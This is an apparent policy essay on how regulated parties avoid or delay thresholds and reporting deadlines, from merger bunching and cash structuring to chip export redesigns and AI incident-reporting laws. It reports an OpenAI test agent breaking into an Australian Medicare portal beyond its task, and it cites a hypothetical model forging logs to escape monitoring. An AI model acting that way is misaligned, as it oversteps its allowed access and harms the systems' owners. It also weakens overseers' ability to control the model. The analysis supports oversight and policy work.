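*How to Get Away with Merger* (Wollmann 2020) answers much of this question through a close study of the dialysis industry. Dialysis patients need treatment several times a week, so a clinic competes only with others nearby. Each clinic is worth about $4 million, so with the reporting threshold at $75 million, a chain could buy 18 clinics without reporting the purchase but would have to report buying 20.

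Wollmann examined more than 4,300 changes of dialysis clinic ownership between 1996 and 2017, about half of them exempt from reporting. The FTC nearly always made the companies sell clinics when a reported deal would have left a local market with one or two owners, but almost never did so when the deal was exempt. After exempt deals that greatly concentrated a local market, patients' survival rate fell by 2 percentage points from 86 per cent, and the share who went to hospital rose by 4 points from 64 per cent. He estimates that requiring reports of every dialysis merger would have brought benefits of about $2.1 billion and cost the agencies $10 million. This leaves out the companies' own compliance costs, but they would have to be enormous to change the conclusion.

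A threshold can let serious harm through even if nobody manipulates anything. Congress assumed that small deals were harmless, but in dialysis that was wrong. *Stealth Mergers and Investment Outcomes* (Aggarwal and Baxamusa, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion about unreported purchases of public companies, where manipulating the price is unlikely. These purchases led to less research spending and fewer patents than reported mergers did. The equivalent for AI would be a dangerous model that really needed only 10^25 operations to train.

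A later study, *The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act at Fifty*, associates the 2001 change with a shift towards deals within the same industry, as Wollmann would expect, but also towards larger deals. The shift towards larger deals is hard to reconcile with a surge in small exempt mergers. The effects also differed sharply between manufacturing and services. However, the study covers only recorded acquisitions, and it may miss small ones because companies have some reason not to publicise them.

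### Deals priced just below the line

Economists test whether companies shrink deals to escape a threshold by counting the deals at each price. Without a threshold, the count should change fairly smoothly as the price rises. Economists therefore fit a curve to the deals further from the threshold and use it to predict how many should lie just below it. If the curve predicts 100 deals and there are 140, the excess, which economists call bunching, is 40 per cent. A matching shortage just above the threshold makes it more likely that the extra deals would otherwise have been there.

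*Stealth Acquisitions and Product Market Competition*, by John Kepler, Vic Naiker and Christopher Stewart, examines whether US mergers from 2001 to 2019 clustered just below the review thresholds. Its abstract reports about 40 per cent more deals there than expected. The figure applies only to a narrow band of prices, so it does not mean that 40 per cent of mergers avoid review.

*Stealth Acquisitions and Product Market Competition* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2021) summarizes several checks on the excess of deals just below the threshold. The excess moved each year when the threshold moved. It did not appear in the hotel and property industries, where deals are exempt at any price, or around the following year's threshold, which did not yet apply. These checks make coincidence unlikely. A later replication with nearly 10,000 deals, described by Financial Forum, also found a spike, which was more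 pronounced among private equity buyers.

Companies appear to do this through the terms of their contracts. Deals just below the line more often include an earnout, a payment that the seller receives only if the business later meets certain goals. Nobody knows what an earnout will be worth, so the buyer has some freedom in valuing it. Suppose a seller wants $140 million. The buyer could offer $128 million and an earnout of up to $15 million, then value the earnout at $5 million, for a total of $133 million. Buyers in these deals also more often keep the acquired company's chief executive and extend its directors' insurance, which may help explain why sellers accept a lower price.

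How a merger-reporting rule defines the price of a deal matters as much as the dollar threshold. In 2020 the FTC ordered the five largest American technology companies to disclose a decade of acquisitions, and learned of more than 1,000 it had not known about. According to Wollmann's *Strategic announcements of nonreportable mergers*, many would have been reportable if the price had included debt, deferred pay and later payments to the sellers. Developers and regulators face the same kind of argument over whether compute used for synthetic data or distillation counts toward a model's total.

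Bunching shows that companies respond to a threshold, but not that the response hurts anyone, because two companies with a harmless merger also save fees, lawyers' time and a month of waiting by pricing it at $133 million. Kepler and his colleagues found other evidence of harm. The bunched deals were more likely to join direct competitors, especially in the same state and in concentrated industries. Rivals' share prices rose when such deals were announced, and in retail the prices of rivals' products rose afterwards. This points to harm in at least some cases. But shares in a rival might also rise because investors expect somebody to buy it next, and the product price data cover only retail.

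Some evidence also points against widespread manipulation. Wollmann warns that people like round numbers. He counted 293 deals at exactly $50 million, but no more than 10 in any neighbouring $100,000 band. A spike would have appeared at that price even without a legal threshold there. This is less of a problem for Kepler and his colleagues, because annual adjustments soon moved the threshold away from a round figure.

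Wollmann found no bunching of dialysis deals just below the threshold, and he points to fines that can exceed $42,000 a day for deliberate avoidance. But he estimated many of the deal values from the number of clinics, so he might have missed prices cut by a few per cent. He also accepts a colleague's point that avoidance looks profitable and hard for the FTC to detect. About 20 sales of a single clinic between large chains had unusually large effects on local competition, which is consistent with some chains buying rivals piece by piece.

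The studies that cover the whole economy, unlike the one on dialysis, also depend on prices that companies choose to publish. About 60 per cent of the deals in Wollmann's later sample had no published price. After the threshold rose, their number grew by nearly 50 per cent relative to deals with a published price. Law firms had warned clients that announcing an exempt merger could draw the agencies' attention to it. Companies below a threshold may therefore become harder to study as well as to regulate.

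### When is it lawful to stay below?

Wollmann says the merger act forbids companies to manipulate a deal's value to avoid a report. But *When Is a Transaction That Avoids HSR a Transaction for Avoidance* (2026), by the law firm HSF Kramer, argues that in the simplest case, where the parties deliberately price a deal just under the threshold, they have not broken the anti-avoidance rule because the buyer really has paid less than the threshold. On that reading, some of the bunching is lawful.

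The government has brought cases against firms for disguising share purchases to avoid filing. In 1987 the British construction company Beazer bought $14.8 million of shares in Koppers, an American company, just below the $15 million filing threshold. A partnership that Beazer had formed with two financial institutions then bought more. The partnership had no controlling owner and no balance sheet, so on paper it did not have to file. Beazer later bought out its partners' shares under terms agreed in advance. In 1992 it agreed to pay a $760,000 penalty.

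An even larger gap comes from the rules on which kinds of deal count. In December 2025 Nvidia paid $20 billion, about 150 times the current threshold, for a non-exclusive licence to the technology of Groq, which designs AI chips. It also hired Groq's founder, president and core engineers. The FTC does not treat a non-exclusive licence as an asset, and hiring people does not count as buying a company, so Nvidia filed nothing, and a lower threshold would not have changed that. Senators Elizabeth Warren and Richard Blumenthal asked whether Nvidia had chosen this structure to avoid review. HSF Kramer thinks the deal had enough real substance to be lawful, since Groq still exists and can license its technology to others.

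### Cash deposits below $10,000

American banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000 to the Treasury, under rules based on the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970. Somebody with $40,000 in cash can easily avoid a report by making five deposits of $8,000 on different days or at different banks. Splitting a transaction to avoid a report is called structuring, and Congress made it a crime in 1986, even when the money itself is legal.

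Waldemar Ratzlaf's case shows how easy it can be to stay below a reporting threshold. In 1988 he owed a Reno casino $160,000 in blackjack debts and came back with $100,000 in cash. The casino told him it would have to report the cash payment but could accept a cashier's cheque without a report. It then provided a limousine and an employee to take him to local banks. He bought a cheque for less than $10,000 at each of several banks.

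A jury convicted Ratzlaf of structuring, but the Supreme Court reversed the conviction by five votes to four in *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994). The statute punished people who broke it "willfully", so the majority held that prosecutors had to prove Ratzlaf knew structuring was illegal, not just that he knew about the reporting requirement and was trying to avoid it. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg pointed out that people may have innocent reasons for keeping a deposit small, such as a fear of burglars.

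Congress removed that requirement within the year. Prosecutors must still show that a person knew about the reporting rule and meant to evade it, but ignorance of the crime of structuring is no longer a defence. This makes the offence much easier to prove. The law also catches people who got their money legally. In 2017 the Treasury's inspector general for tax administration reviewed the tax authorities' structuring seizures and found that most of the money it could trace had come from legal sources. Congress limited such seizures in 2019.

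Nobody can measure structuring the way Kepler and his colleagues measured bunching, because successful structuring produces no currency report to count. Prosecutions show that it happens but not how common it is. Banks also file separate reports on suspicious patterns of small deposits, but only when a clerk or a computer program notices them.

### The A800 and the H800

Detecting threshold avoidance in AI chips doesn't require statistics, because the manufacturer publishes the specifications. On October 7, 2022, the Commerce Department began to require a licence for selling certain chips to China. The rule applied only to chips that exceeded both a limit on processing power and a limit on interconnect speed, the rate at which a chip exchanges data with other chips. A manufacturer could therefore avoid the rule by keeping a chip under just one of the limits.

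Within about a month, Nvidia offered Chinese customers the A800, essentially its A100 with a slower interconnect, and openly presented it as meeting the government's test. It did the same with its next generation of chips, selling the H800 in place of the H100.

| Chip | Processing score (limit 4,800) | Interconnect, gigabytes per second (2022 limit 600) |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | about 5,000 | 600 |
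| A800 | about 5,000 | 400 |
| H100 | about 15,800 | 900 |
| H800 | about 15,800 | 400 |
| H20 | about 2,400 | 900 |

The processing score multiplies the number of operations per second, in trillions, by the length in bits of the numbers involved. The A800 and H800 had no reduction in this score. A slow interconnect delays large training runs, which spread the work over thousands of chips, but engineers can reduce the delay by having chips calculate while they wait for data. The Chinese developer DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s.

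In October 2023 the Commerce Department dropped the interconnect test and relied on the processing score, which put both chips above the threshold and closed a gap that had lasted about a year. It also added a limit based on performance density, the score divided by the chip's area, to keep buyers from simply combining many small but advanced chips. That December the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, warned manufacturers that if they redesigned a chip to get around a threshold and enable AI work in China, she would put export controls on the new chip the next day.

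Nvidia redesigned anyway, producing the H20. It has about half the permitted processing score, but its fast memory and full interconnect suit it to running models after training. This time Nvidia had to give up much more performance to stay below the threshold, so the new measures did work to some extent. The government required a licence for the H20 in April 2025, then allowed sales that summer in return for a share of the revenue. In December 2025 President Trump said he would allow sales of the H200, which has more than six times the H20's processing score, and in January 2026 the Commerce Department began to consider such chips case by case. That decision weakened the controls far more than Nvidia's redesign had. The debate was still going on in November 2026, when Amodei listed tighter chip controls among the ways to hold China back.

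### Would a training run be as easy to adjust?

Avoidance was easy in these cases when people could stay below the threshold and keep nearly everything they wanted. It took Ratzlaf an afternoon, and Nvidia gave up some interconnect speed. A developer whose planned run is slightly over the threshold is in the same position, since stopping at 9.9 × 10^25 operations instead of 1.01 × 10^26 uses 2 per cent less compute and would hardly affect the model.

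Staying below a threshold would put the leading developers at a large disadvantage. If the threshold were 10^26 operations, a developer that wanted to use 5 × 10^26 would have to give up 80 per cent of them. Frontier training compute doubles roughly every six months, so a company that stopped at the threshold while its rivals continued would have half their compute after six months and a quarter after a year. Developers somewhat behind the frontier are therefore more likely to bunch just below the threshold.

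Training is also harder to split than cash, because five $8,000 deposits still add up to $40,000 but two half-sized runs do not produce one full-sized model. Developers can divide training into stages, but SB 53 counts the compute used in later stages toward the total. The Groq deal is a closer parallel, because the buyer got much of what it wanted by a route that the definition leaves out. Developers could do the same for a model's capabilities through distillation and heavier use of inference.

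How hard firms try to stay below a threshold also depends on what they gain by it. An exempt merger is almost never challenged, which can be worth a great deal to the buyer. SB 53 mostly requires documents and reports, and few companies would accept a weaker model to avoid those. A 60-to-90-day wait or the risk of a shutdown order would be a much stronger reason to stay below. If developers ignore the threshold in SB 53, that will be weak evidence of how they would treat the same number in a stricter law.

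Regulators would also struggle to detect avoidance from compute totals alone. Kepler and his colleagues had nearly two decades of mergers to study, whereas only a few companies train frontier models, each a few times a year at most, so there will be too few runs near 10^26 operations to plot a distribution. Developers also report their own compute, so regulators can't check a public specification, as they could for the A800. A run might end at 9.9 × 10^25 operations because the developer wanted to stay below the threshold, had a fixed budget or lacked data. To tell these apart, a regulator would need to know how large a run the developer originally planned and, if the plan changed, why.

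## When the reporting clock starts

A company that can't avoid a reporting duty may still be able to delay it. Every reporting deadline has a time limit and an event that starts the clock, and the event can matter more than the limit. Typically an incident happens, some sign of it reaches the company, somebody there works out what happened, and the company then decides whether the incident meets the legal definition. The later in this sequence the clock starts, the more control the company has over the reporting date. A three-day limit that starts with a formal decision can produce a report months later than a 30-day limit that starts with the first sign of an incident.

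### The clocks in AI rules

California's SB 53 gives a developer 15 days to report after "discovering the critical safety incident", according to Counsel Stack's copy of the act. On a broad reading, the 15 days start when the developer's staff learn what the model did. On a narrow reading, the developer must also discover that the event was a *critical safety incident*, which may mean finishing a legal analysis of catastrophic risk. A company that spent a month on this analysis would still have 15 days to report under the narrow reading. The broad reading seems better. The act lets a developer amend its report if it discovers more later, so the drafters evidently expected some first reports to be incomplete.

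The act's 24-hour limit for reporting an imminent danger starts only when the developer discovers the danger, so a developer that hasn't yet assessed it could argue that the limit hasn't started.

New York's RAISE Act gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. The legal alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* quotes the final wording, under which the clock starts with either a determination that an incident has occurred or the developer's "learning facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that one has. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) lists this standard and the shorter deadline among the differences from California's SB 53.

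Changing the event that starts the clock could speed up reporting more than shortening the deadline. Suppose engineers read a transcript in which a model forged its logs to escape monitoring, and the company's lawyers decide 21 days later that the event qualifies. On the narrow reading of SB 53, the report is due 36 days after the engineers read the transcript. If the clock started when they read it, the report would be due on day 15. Shortening the limit to 72 hours as well would make it due on day 3.

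New York's two starting events are joined by "or", which a developer might read to mean that meeting either deadline is enough. That reading would leave the reasonable-belief wording with almost no effect, because companies nearly always learn the facts before they make a determination. A better argument for delay is that the belief must concern a critical safety incident, which New York defines as California does. A developer could know exactly what its model did and still deny that the facts showed "materially increased catastrophic risk".

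The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, sets deadlines by the kind of harm:

- two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, such as the theft of a model's weights;
- ten days for a death;
- fifteen days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or for a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights.

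Developers get more time to report a death than a hacked server, presumably because a hack may still be spreading. All four periods run from when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved. This is fair to a developer whose customer misused a model, since it may not hear about the case for weeks. But a developer can also avoid the deadline by not checking whether its model was involved.

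Anthropic's draft federal bill, the AEGIS Act, starts its clock later than any of these. CNA reports that the outside evaluators' 72 hours would begin only when they complete their assessment. Under the duty as reported, an evaluator that found on the second day of a six-week review that a model could help someone build a biological weapon could lawfully wait another 43 days to report it. The evaluator might also hold the assessment open while the developer comments on a draft. The bill would separately require developers to report major safety incidents to the department, according to Baker Botts, whose summary gives no deadline.

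Automated monitoring makes all these starting events harder to apply. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that OpenAI is using about 7,000 processors, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day, to have its models search about 50 petabytes of data for misbehaving agents. A model is therefore likely to read an incriminating transcript before any person does. If the model raises an alert on Monday and an employee opens it on Friday, SB 53 and the RAISE Act do not specify which day counts as the day the developer discovered the incident or learned the facts. Starting the clock only when an employee reads an alert would let a company gain time by employing too few people to read them, but starting it at every alert would include a great many false alarms.

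### When is a company "aware" of a data breach?

European rules on personal data breaches also have to define when the reporting clock starts. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, it starts when a company becomes aware of the breach. Article 33 requires the company to report the breach to the regulator within 72 hours of that point, where feasible, and to explain why if it takes longer.

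The regulation does not define "aware". The European Data Protection Board, which represents the national regulators, interprets it in its guidelines as a reasonable degree of certainty that a security incident has compromised personal data. If a customer reports a fake email containing details only the company should have, the company may investigate briefly, and the 72 hours start when it finds evidence of an intrusion. The board wants the investigation to begin promptly but sets no limit in days. Some time to investigate is sensible because most tips don't reveal a breach, but it means the strict deadline starts only after a period of uncertain length.

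The Irish Data Protection Commission tested the limits of this allowance in a case against Twitter. A bug in the company's Android app made some users' protected tweets public when they changed their email address. An outside researcher reported it on December 26, 2018. By January 3, lawyers at the American parent company had decided to treat it as a possible data breach. But someone didn't follow the internal procedure, and the data protection officer of the Irish subsidiary, which was legally responsible for European users, didn't hear of it until January 7. The subsidiary told the commission the next day.

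Twitter had reported well within 72 hours if the clock started on January 7. The commission counted from January 3 at the latest, which made the report late, because the subsidiary should have had a process that kept it informed. It fined the subsidiary €450,000 in December 2020. AI developers also divide their work, as Anthropic did when it ran its hacking tests with Irregular. If a contractor sees an escape first, a developer could claim not to have discovered it until the contractor's message reached the right department. The Irish decision is a good precedent against that claim, although it does not bind anyone interpreting American law.

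In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the deadline to 96 hours and requiring companies to report a breach to the regulator only if it is likely to pose a high risk to people. The European Parliament and the member states must agree before the change can take effect. The clock would still start when the company becomes aware of the breach. In Twitter's case, even a 96-hour limit would have expired on January 7, a day before the company reported, though the bug might not have met the new high-risk test. For many companies, that test would probably matter more than the extra day.

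### Four business days after a finding

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) chose a later starting event. Under a rule it adopted in July 2023, a listed company must disclose a cyberattack within four business days of deciding for itself that the attack is material, meaning important to a reasonable investor.

The SEC saw the risk and required companies to decide "without unreasonable delay" after discovering the incident. It also gave examples of unreasonable delay, such as postponing a meeting of the board committee responsible for the decision, or rewriting internal procedures to allow more time. But a company that keeps investigating in good faith has no fixed deadline for deciding.

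Two early filings show how much the timing can vary. Microsoft detected an intrusion by Russian state hackers on January 12, 2024, and disclosed it a week later. Hewlett Packard Enterprise learned on December 12, 2023, that hackers had been in its email system, and disclosed it 43 days later, on January 24. Neither company had determined that its incident was material when it filed, so under the rule their clocks had not started. Neither report was late, and both companies could have waited longer.

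These filings also show that companies sometimes report earlier than they must. In May 2024 Erik Gerding, then director of the SEC's corporation finance division, encouraged companies to report incidents they had not found material under a different heading, because investors might assume that any incident in this part of the form was serious. That makes the filings easier to interpret, but outsiders still can't easily judge delay. They can check whether a company filed within four business days of the date it says it found an incident material, but they can rarely tell whether it should have reached that finding sooner.

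The SEC's rules for stock exchanges and other critical market systems start the clock much earlier, requiring immediate notice once there is a reasonable basis to conclude that an intrusion has occurred. Intercontinental Exchange, which owns the New York Stock Exchange, learned in April 2021 that hackers might have got into its network. It took four days to assess the intrusion and conclude that it was minor. In May 2024 the company agreed to pay $10 million for not giving notice immediately. Two SEC commissioners objected that the penalty was excessive for a minor incident, a fair concern about any clock that starts before the company knows how serious the problem is.

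### General Motors and the word "defect"

Carmakers must tell the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration about a defect within five working days of determining that it affects safety. General Motors (GM) is the best-known example of this rule working badly.

GM installed an ignition switch that turned too easily in the Chevrolet Cobalt and several other models. A heavy key ring or a knock from the driver's knee could switch off the engine while the car was moving, which also disabled the airbags. GM engineers knew by 2005 that the cars could stall this way, but they classed it as a customer convenience problem. In 2006 an engineer approved a stronger switch without changing its part number, so later investigators had trouble seeing why newer cars behaved differently.

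On January 31, 2014, a committee of GM executives decided on a recall, and the company notified the regulator on February 7, exactly five working days later. Measured from the committee's decision, GM was on time, but its engineers had first learned of the stalling about nine years earlier. In May 2014, GM admitted that it had reported too late and paid a $35 million penalty. According to a later settlement with federal prosecutors, some staff knew of the safety defect by the spring of 2012, some 20 months before the recall. GM's compensation fund eventually accepted claims for 124 deaths.

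When the clock depends on what a company has concluded, its staff also have a reason not to write the conclusion down. The regulator's 2014 agreement with GM reproduced a 2008 training presentation that told employees which words to keep out of their reports. They were to avoid "safety", replace "defect" with "does not perform to design", and replace "problem" with "issue" or "condition". GM could defend some of the advice, since the list also included "rolling sarcophagus", which lawyers could have quoted against the company. But the reporting duty is defined in terms of "defect" and "safety", and the agreement required GM to stop discouraging its staff from using those words.

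The equivalent in an AI company would be telling staff to write "unexpected tool use" instead of "loss of control". SB 53 might even encourage this, because an engineer who uses the statute's own terms in an internal message leaves evidence of when the company discovered the incident. New York's reasonable-belief wording is less vulnerable to this because it depends on the facts the company learned, whatever its staff called them.

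### The Medicare breach in Australia

A 2026 OpenAI case can be used to compare all these clocks. In an internal test, OpenAI asked an unreleased agent to research medical spending in Australia. The agent first tried to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. When that failed, it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance system, according to the timeline in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on documents the government tabled in parliament. The agent read parts of internal program files and settings, and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that it had accessed patients' records.

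OpenAI discovered the breach only after the attack on Hugging Face led it to search its old training and evaluation runs. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* reports that the agent accessed the files on June 18, OpenAI learned of it in August, and OpenAI told the government on September 10. The exact date of discovery is not public, but OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident internally by August 12.

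The email arrived just under 83 days after the break-in. In eastern Australian time, the break-in happened at around 4 or 5 a.m. on June 19 and the email arrived at 2:42 a.m. on September 10. Counting from June 18 to September 10 gives 84 days, but that mixes the American date of the break-in with the Australian date of the email.

The table shows when each clock would have expired if it had applied. Most would not have applied. The portal contained no personal data, for example, and SB 53 would probably not have treated the breach as a critical safety incident. Where a clock starts at discovery or awareness, the table counts from August 12, the latest possible date.

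| Clock | What starts it | Start in this case | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical 72 hours from the event | The break-in | June 19 | June 22 |
| GDPR, 72 hours | Awareness | August 12 or earlier | August 15 or earlier |
| RAISE Act, 72 hours | Determination, or facts supporting a reasonable belief | August 12 or earlier, if the recorded facts were enough | August 15 or earlier |
| EU code, 5 days for a serious cyber breach | Awareness of the model's involvement | August 12 or earlier | August 17 or earlier |
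| SB 53, 15 days | Discovery | August 12 or earlier | August 27 or earlier |
| SEC, 4 business days | The company's finding that the incident is material | Unknown; no public finding | Unknown |
| Vehicle defects, 5 working days | The company's determination of a safety defect | Unknown; no comparable decision made public | Unknown |
| AEGIS draft, 72 hours | An evaluator completes its assessment | Unknown; no public assessment | Unknown |

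OpenAI would have missed every fixed deadline. It sent its email at least 29 days after it discovered the breach, nearly twice the time SB 53 allows. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said the company had taken "way too long", according to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026).

But most of the delay may have come before any of these deadlines could start. If OpenAI discovered the breach on August 12, 54 of the 83 days had already passed. A report would then have been due 69 days after the break-in under a 15-day limit and 57 days after it under a 72-hour limit, a difference of only 12 days. Immediate discovery would have brought the report forward by 54 days. Starting the clock at the break-in itself would not solve this, because OpenAI would have missed a 72-hour deadline on June 22 without knowing that anything had happened.

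Neither SB 53 nor New York's law requires a developer to tell the organisation that its model broke into, except perhaps in an emergency, so OpenAI could have reported on time in both states without the agency that ran the portal knowing. Under SB 53, OpenAI would have reported to California's Office of Emergency Services, and the act's list of bodies that may receive a copy doesn't mention foreign governments. According to the New York State Senate's text of the amending bill, New York's office may share reports with "other governmental entities" at its discretion, and these might include Australia's.

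Even after OpenAI sent its notice, about 35 hours passed before anyone at Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, saw it. OpenAI had emailed an address that the agency provides for security tips from the public, and staff found the message during a daily check of the inbox. The agency confirmed the flaw on September 15 and took the portal offline that evening. The prime minister's office heard on September 19, nine days after OpenAI sent the email. A law that treats the duty to report as met once the developer sends a notice would not account for this delay. The law could instead require the developer to contact a named official and obtain an acknowledgement.

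### Time to investigate

OpenAI attributed its delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. The need to check facts is the main argument for longer reporting deadlines, and it is partly persuasive. An agent may claim in its transcript to have broken into a system when the attempt failed or never happened, and a false report could lead a government to shut down a public service unnecessarily. Investigators who have to write reports in the first three days also have less time to contain the damage.

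The number of incidents also matters. OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations about incidents involving its agents, after searching billions of runs. If every suspicion started a 72-hour clock, agencies would receive many reports that their senders later withdrew. The European proposal to limit GDPR reports to high-risk breaches is partly a response to such overload. A deadline that starts with discovery can also discourage companies from looking for incidents. OpenAI found the Medicare breach only because it searched, and its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed at the Australian inquiry that the breach might otherwise never have been discovered.

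In this case the month of investigation is hard to justify. Services Australia needed four days, including a weekend, to confirm the flaw after reading the email. Its access to the server helped, which is a reason to involve the victim early. OpenAI probably needed time to establish that the agent had read no patient records, but it needed much less to report that the agent had got into the server. The portal stayed online for 34 days after August 12 with a flaw that someone else could have found.

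The usual answer is to separate a short early notice from a full report. The company first describes what it has seen and what it does not yet know, then later reports causes, consequences and repairs. The GDPR already lets companies supply information in phases. The EU code requires updates at least every four weeks while an incident is unresolved and a final report within 60 days of its resolution. SB 53 and the RAISE Act are weaker here because a developer that learns more after its first report "may" amend it but does not have to. A shorter deadline in either state could therefore produce early reports that contain little information and that developers never complete.

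A private notice to the victim can also come before any public statement, which avoids publicizing an unfixed flaw. This removes most of the security argument for delay, but the burden on the investigators remains.

OpenAI's Kwon told the inquiry that it was "better to inform even with partial information". KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that the company now notifies affected parties before it fully understands an incident. It also monitors models in real time during training, which Kwon said had allowed it to tell the New South Wales government about another hack within 48 hours. This is one case, and the company reported it while under heavy criticism, but it shows that better monitoring can remove a delay that a shorter legal deadline would not.

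OpenAI's rules for telling the public are looser. Under a framework it announced in mid-September, six days after the email to Services Australia, it aims to publish simple incidents within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* describes a "slow track" with no fixed timetable for complex cases, including those where OpenAI may need to notify someone outside the company. The Medicare breach would probably have been handled on this track. OpenAI and Anthropic both told the inquiry that they would welcome mandatory reporting, which the Australian government is considering. If Australia copies the slow track into law, the incidents that affect outsiders most will have no reporting deadline.

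## What happens when the regulated party interprets the trigger

An AI developer usually has to decide for itself whether its model or incident meets a legal definition, because at first nobody else has the facts. If it decides that the definition isn't met, it files nothing, and its decision stands until somebody challenges it. Self-classification is common and often works. Taxpayers declare their own income, for example, but employers and banks report many of the same payments separately, so a false return is fairly easy to spot. Self-classification works much less well when the rule depends on a vague word, one answer is far worse for the party giving it, and nobody else is well placed to correct it.

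The War Powers Resolution has produced the fullest public record of a regulated party interpreting its own trigger. Congress passed it over President Nixon's veto in 1973, after years of undeclared war in Vietnam. It gives a president 60 days to end a military operation that Congress has not authorised. The limit depends on the word "hostilities", which the Resolution does not define, and presidents have interpreted it for themselves ever since.

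### From the 48-hour report to the 60-day limit

*Law and the Iran War, After the First 60 Days* (Anderson, 2026) describes the two provisions that set the limit. Under section 4(a)(1), the president must report to Congress within 48 hours of sending forces into hostilities, or into circumstances that clearly show hostilities are imminent. Section 5(b) then gives him 60 days to end the use of those forces unless Congress authorises it. The 60 days start when he submits the report or when it was due, whichever is earlier, so on paper he gains no time by filing late. He can add up to 30 days by certifying that the troops need the time to withdraw safely. An unauthorised operation could therefore last at most 92 days, including the two days for the report.

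Congress does not have to vote for the limit to apply. If it stays silent, the operation is supposed to end.

Section 4 also requires a report when combat-equipped forces enter another country's territory, airspace or waters, and when their number there rises substantially. Neither report starts the 60-day clock. Presidents therefore usually say they are reporting "consistent with" the Resolution and don't name a subsection, which lets their lawyers argue later that the clock never started. "Pursuant to" might concede that the Resolution binds the president, and "consistent with" avoids that. Presidents had filed 137 reports by November 2026.

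### What presidents have meant by "hostilities"

The drafters of the War Powers Resolution chose "hostilities" over "armed conflict" because it was somewhat broader, according to a House committee report quoted in Just Security's *What the Iran War Reveals About the War Powers Resolution* (2026). The word could cover a confrontation in which nobody had fired a shot but there was "a clear and present danger of armed conflict". The committee did not put this explanation in the bill.

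In May 1975 Cambodian forces seized an American container ship, the *Mayaguez*, and President Ford sent marines to recover it. His report to Congress cited section 4(a)(1), which presidents have otherwise almost always avoided. But the operation was over by the time he filed the report, so triggering the 60-day limit had no practical effect.

The same year, the State Department's legal adviser gave Congress a narrower definition. Hostilities meant American units "actively engaged in exchanges of fire" with enemy units, and imminent hostilities meant a serious risk to American forces from hostile fire. Just Security argues that Congress's views should outweigh the executive branch's later ones, because Congress passed the law and the executive tried to veto it. The committee report is good evidence of what Congress intended, but it is not law, and Congress has not added a definition in the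 five decades since.

Presidents have also treated one long conflict as several short ones. In 1987 and 1988 American and Iranian forces clashed repeatedly in the Persian Gulf. The Reagan administration reported each clash separately and sometimes added that it considered the matter closed. Counted this way, no clash lasted 60 days, although the conflict went on for at least ten months. Critics call this "salami slicing". The United States later defended its actions before the International Court of Justice by citing Iran's "recurring pattern of attacks", which treats the same events as one conflict. The Obama administration filed a series of reports in 2014 about air strikes on Islamic State, and the Biden administration filed another series in 2023 and 2024 about Iran-backed militias.

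In Libya in 2011, the Obama administration relied on the meaning of the word. It had reported the air campaign at the start, and the bombing was still going on when the 60 days ended on May 20. It then argued that American operations no longer amounted to hostilities, for four reasons taken together:

- The United States had a limited mission in support of NATO.
- It had no ground troops, and its forces were in little danger.
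- The conflict was unlikely to escalate.
- American strikes were mostly confined to air defences and selected drone targets.

These reasons distinguish Libya from Vietnam, but the Resolution contains none of them. Together they could exempt a great deal of aerial bombing, however many people it killed. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (OLC), whose opinions normally guide the executive branch, disagreed, but President Obama followed other lawyers' advice. The House voted 268–145 to rebuke him.

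In November 2025 the Trump administration made a similar argument about its strikes on boats that it said were carrying drugs in the Caribbean and the eastern Pacific. An unnamed official told the *Washington Post* that the Resolution covers operations that put American service members in harm's way, and that the boats' crews were too far away to endanger any. On this reading, the more one-sided an attack is, the less the law applies. But the administration had reported such a strike in September. Just Security points out that neither of the other grounds for a report could have applied, so the administration must have regarded that strike as hostilities.

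### The Iran war

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, 2026. Trump reported the operation on March 2, which put the War Powers Resolution deadline at May 1. That day he wrote to Congress that there had been no exchange of fire since a ceasefire on April 7 and that the hostilities "have terminated". The News' *Trump admin claims war with Iran is over* quotes an unnamed official who said on April 30 that the hostilities had ended "for War Powers Resolution purposes".

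In the letter, Trump conceded that hostilities had begun on February 28, an admission presidents usually avoid, so the dispute was about whether they had ended. The US Navy had been blockading Iranian ports since April 13. On April 19 it fired on an Iranian-flagged ship to disable its engine, and marines then seized the ship. CBS News' *Trump tells Congress "hostilities" with Iran have "terminated"* (2026) reports that more than 50,000 American service members were still in the Middle East. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had said these forces could resume action "at the push of a button". Trump told an audience in Florida "We're in a war" on the same day he sent the letter.

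His statement about exchanges of fire may have been literally true on May 1, because the accounts of April 19 mention only American fire and the 1975 definition requires an exchange of fire with enemy units. But the same definition treats a serious risk from hostile fire as imminent hostilities, and forces blockading a hostile coast plainly face that risk. Section 5(b) is also a problem for the administration because it requires the president to end the *use* of the forces he reported, and the blockade was a continuing use of them if it was part of the same operation. Senator Kelly's office argues in its *Letter to OLC* (2026) that the blockade itself constitutes hostilities and that both sides kept using lethal force during the ceasefire.

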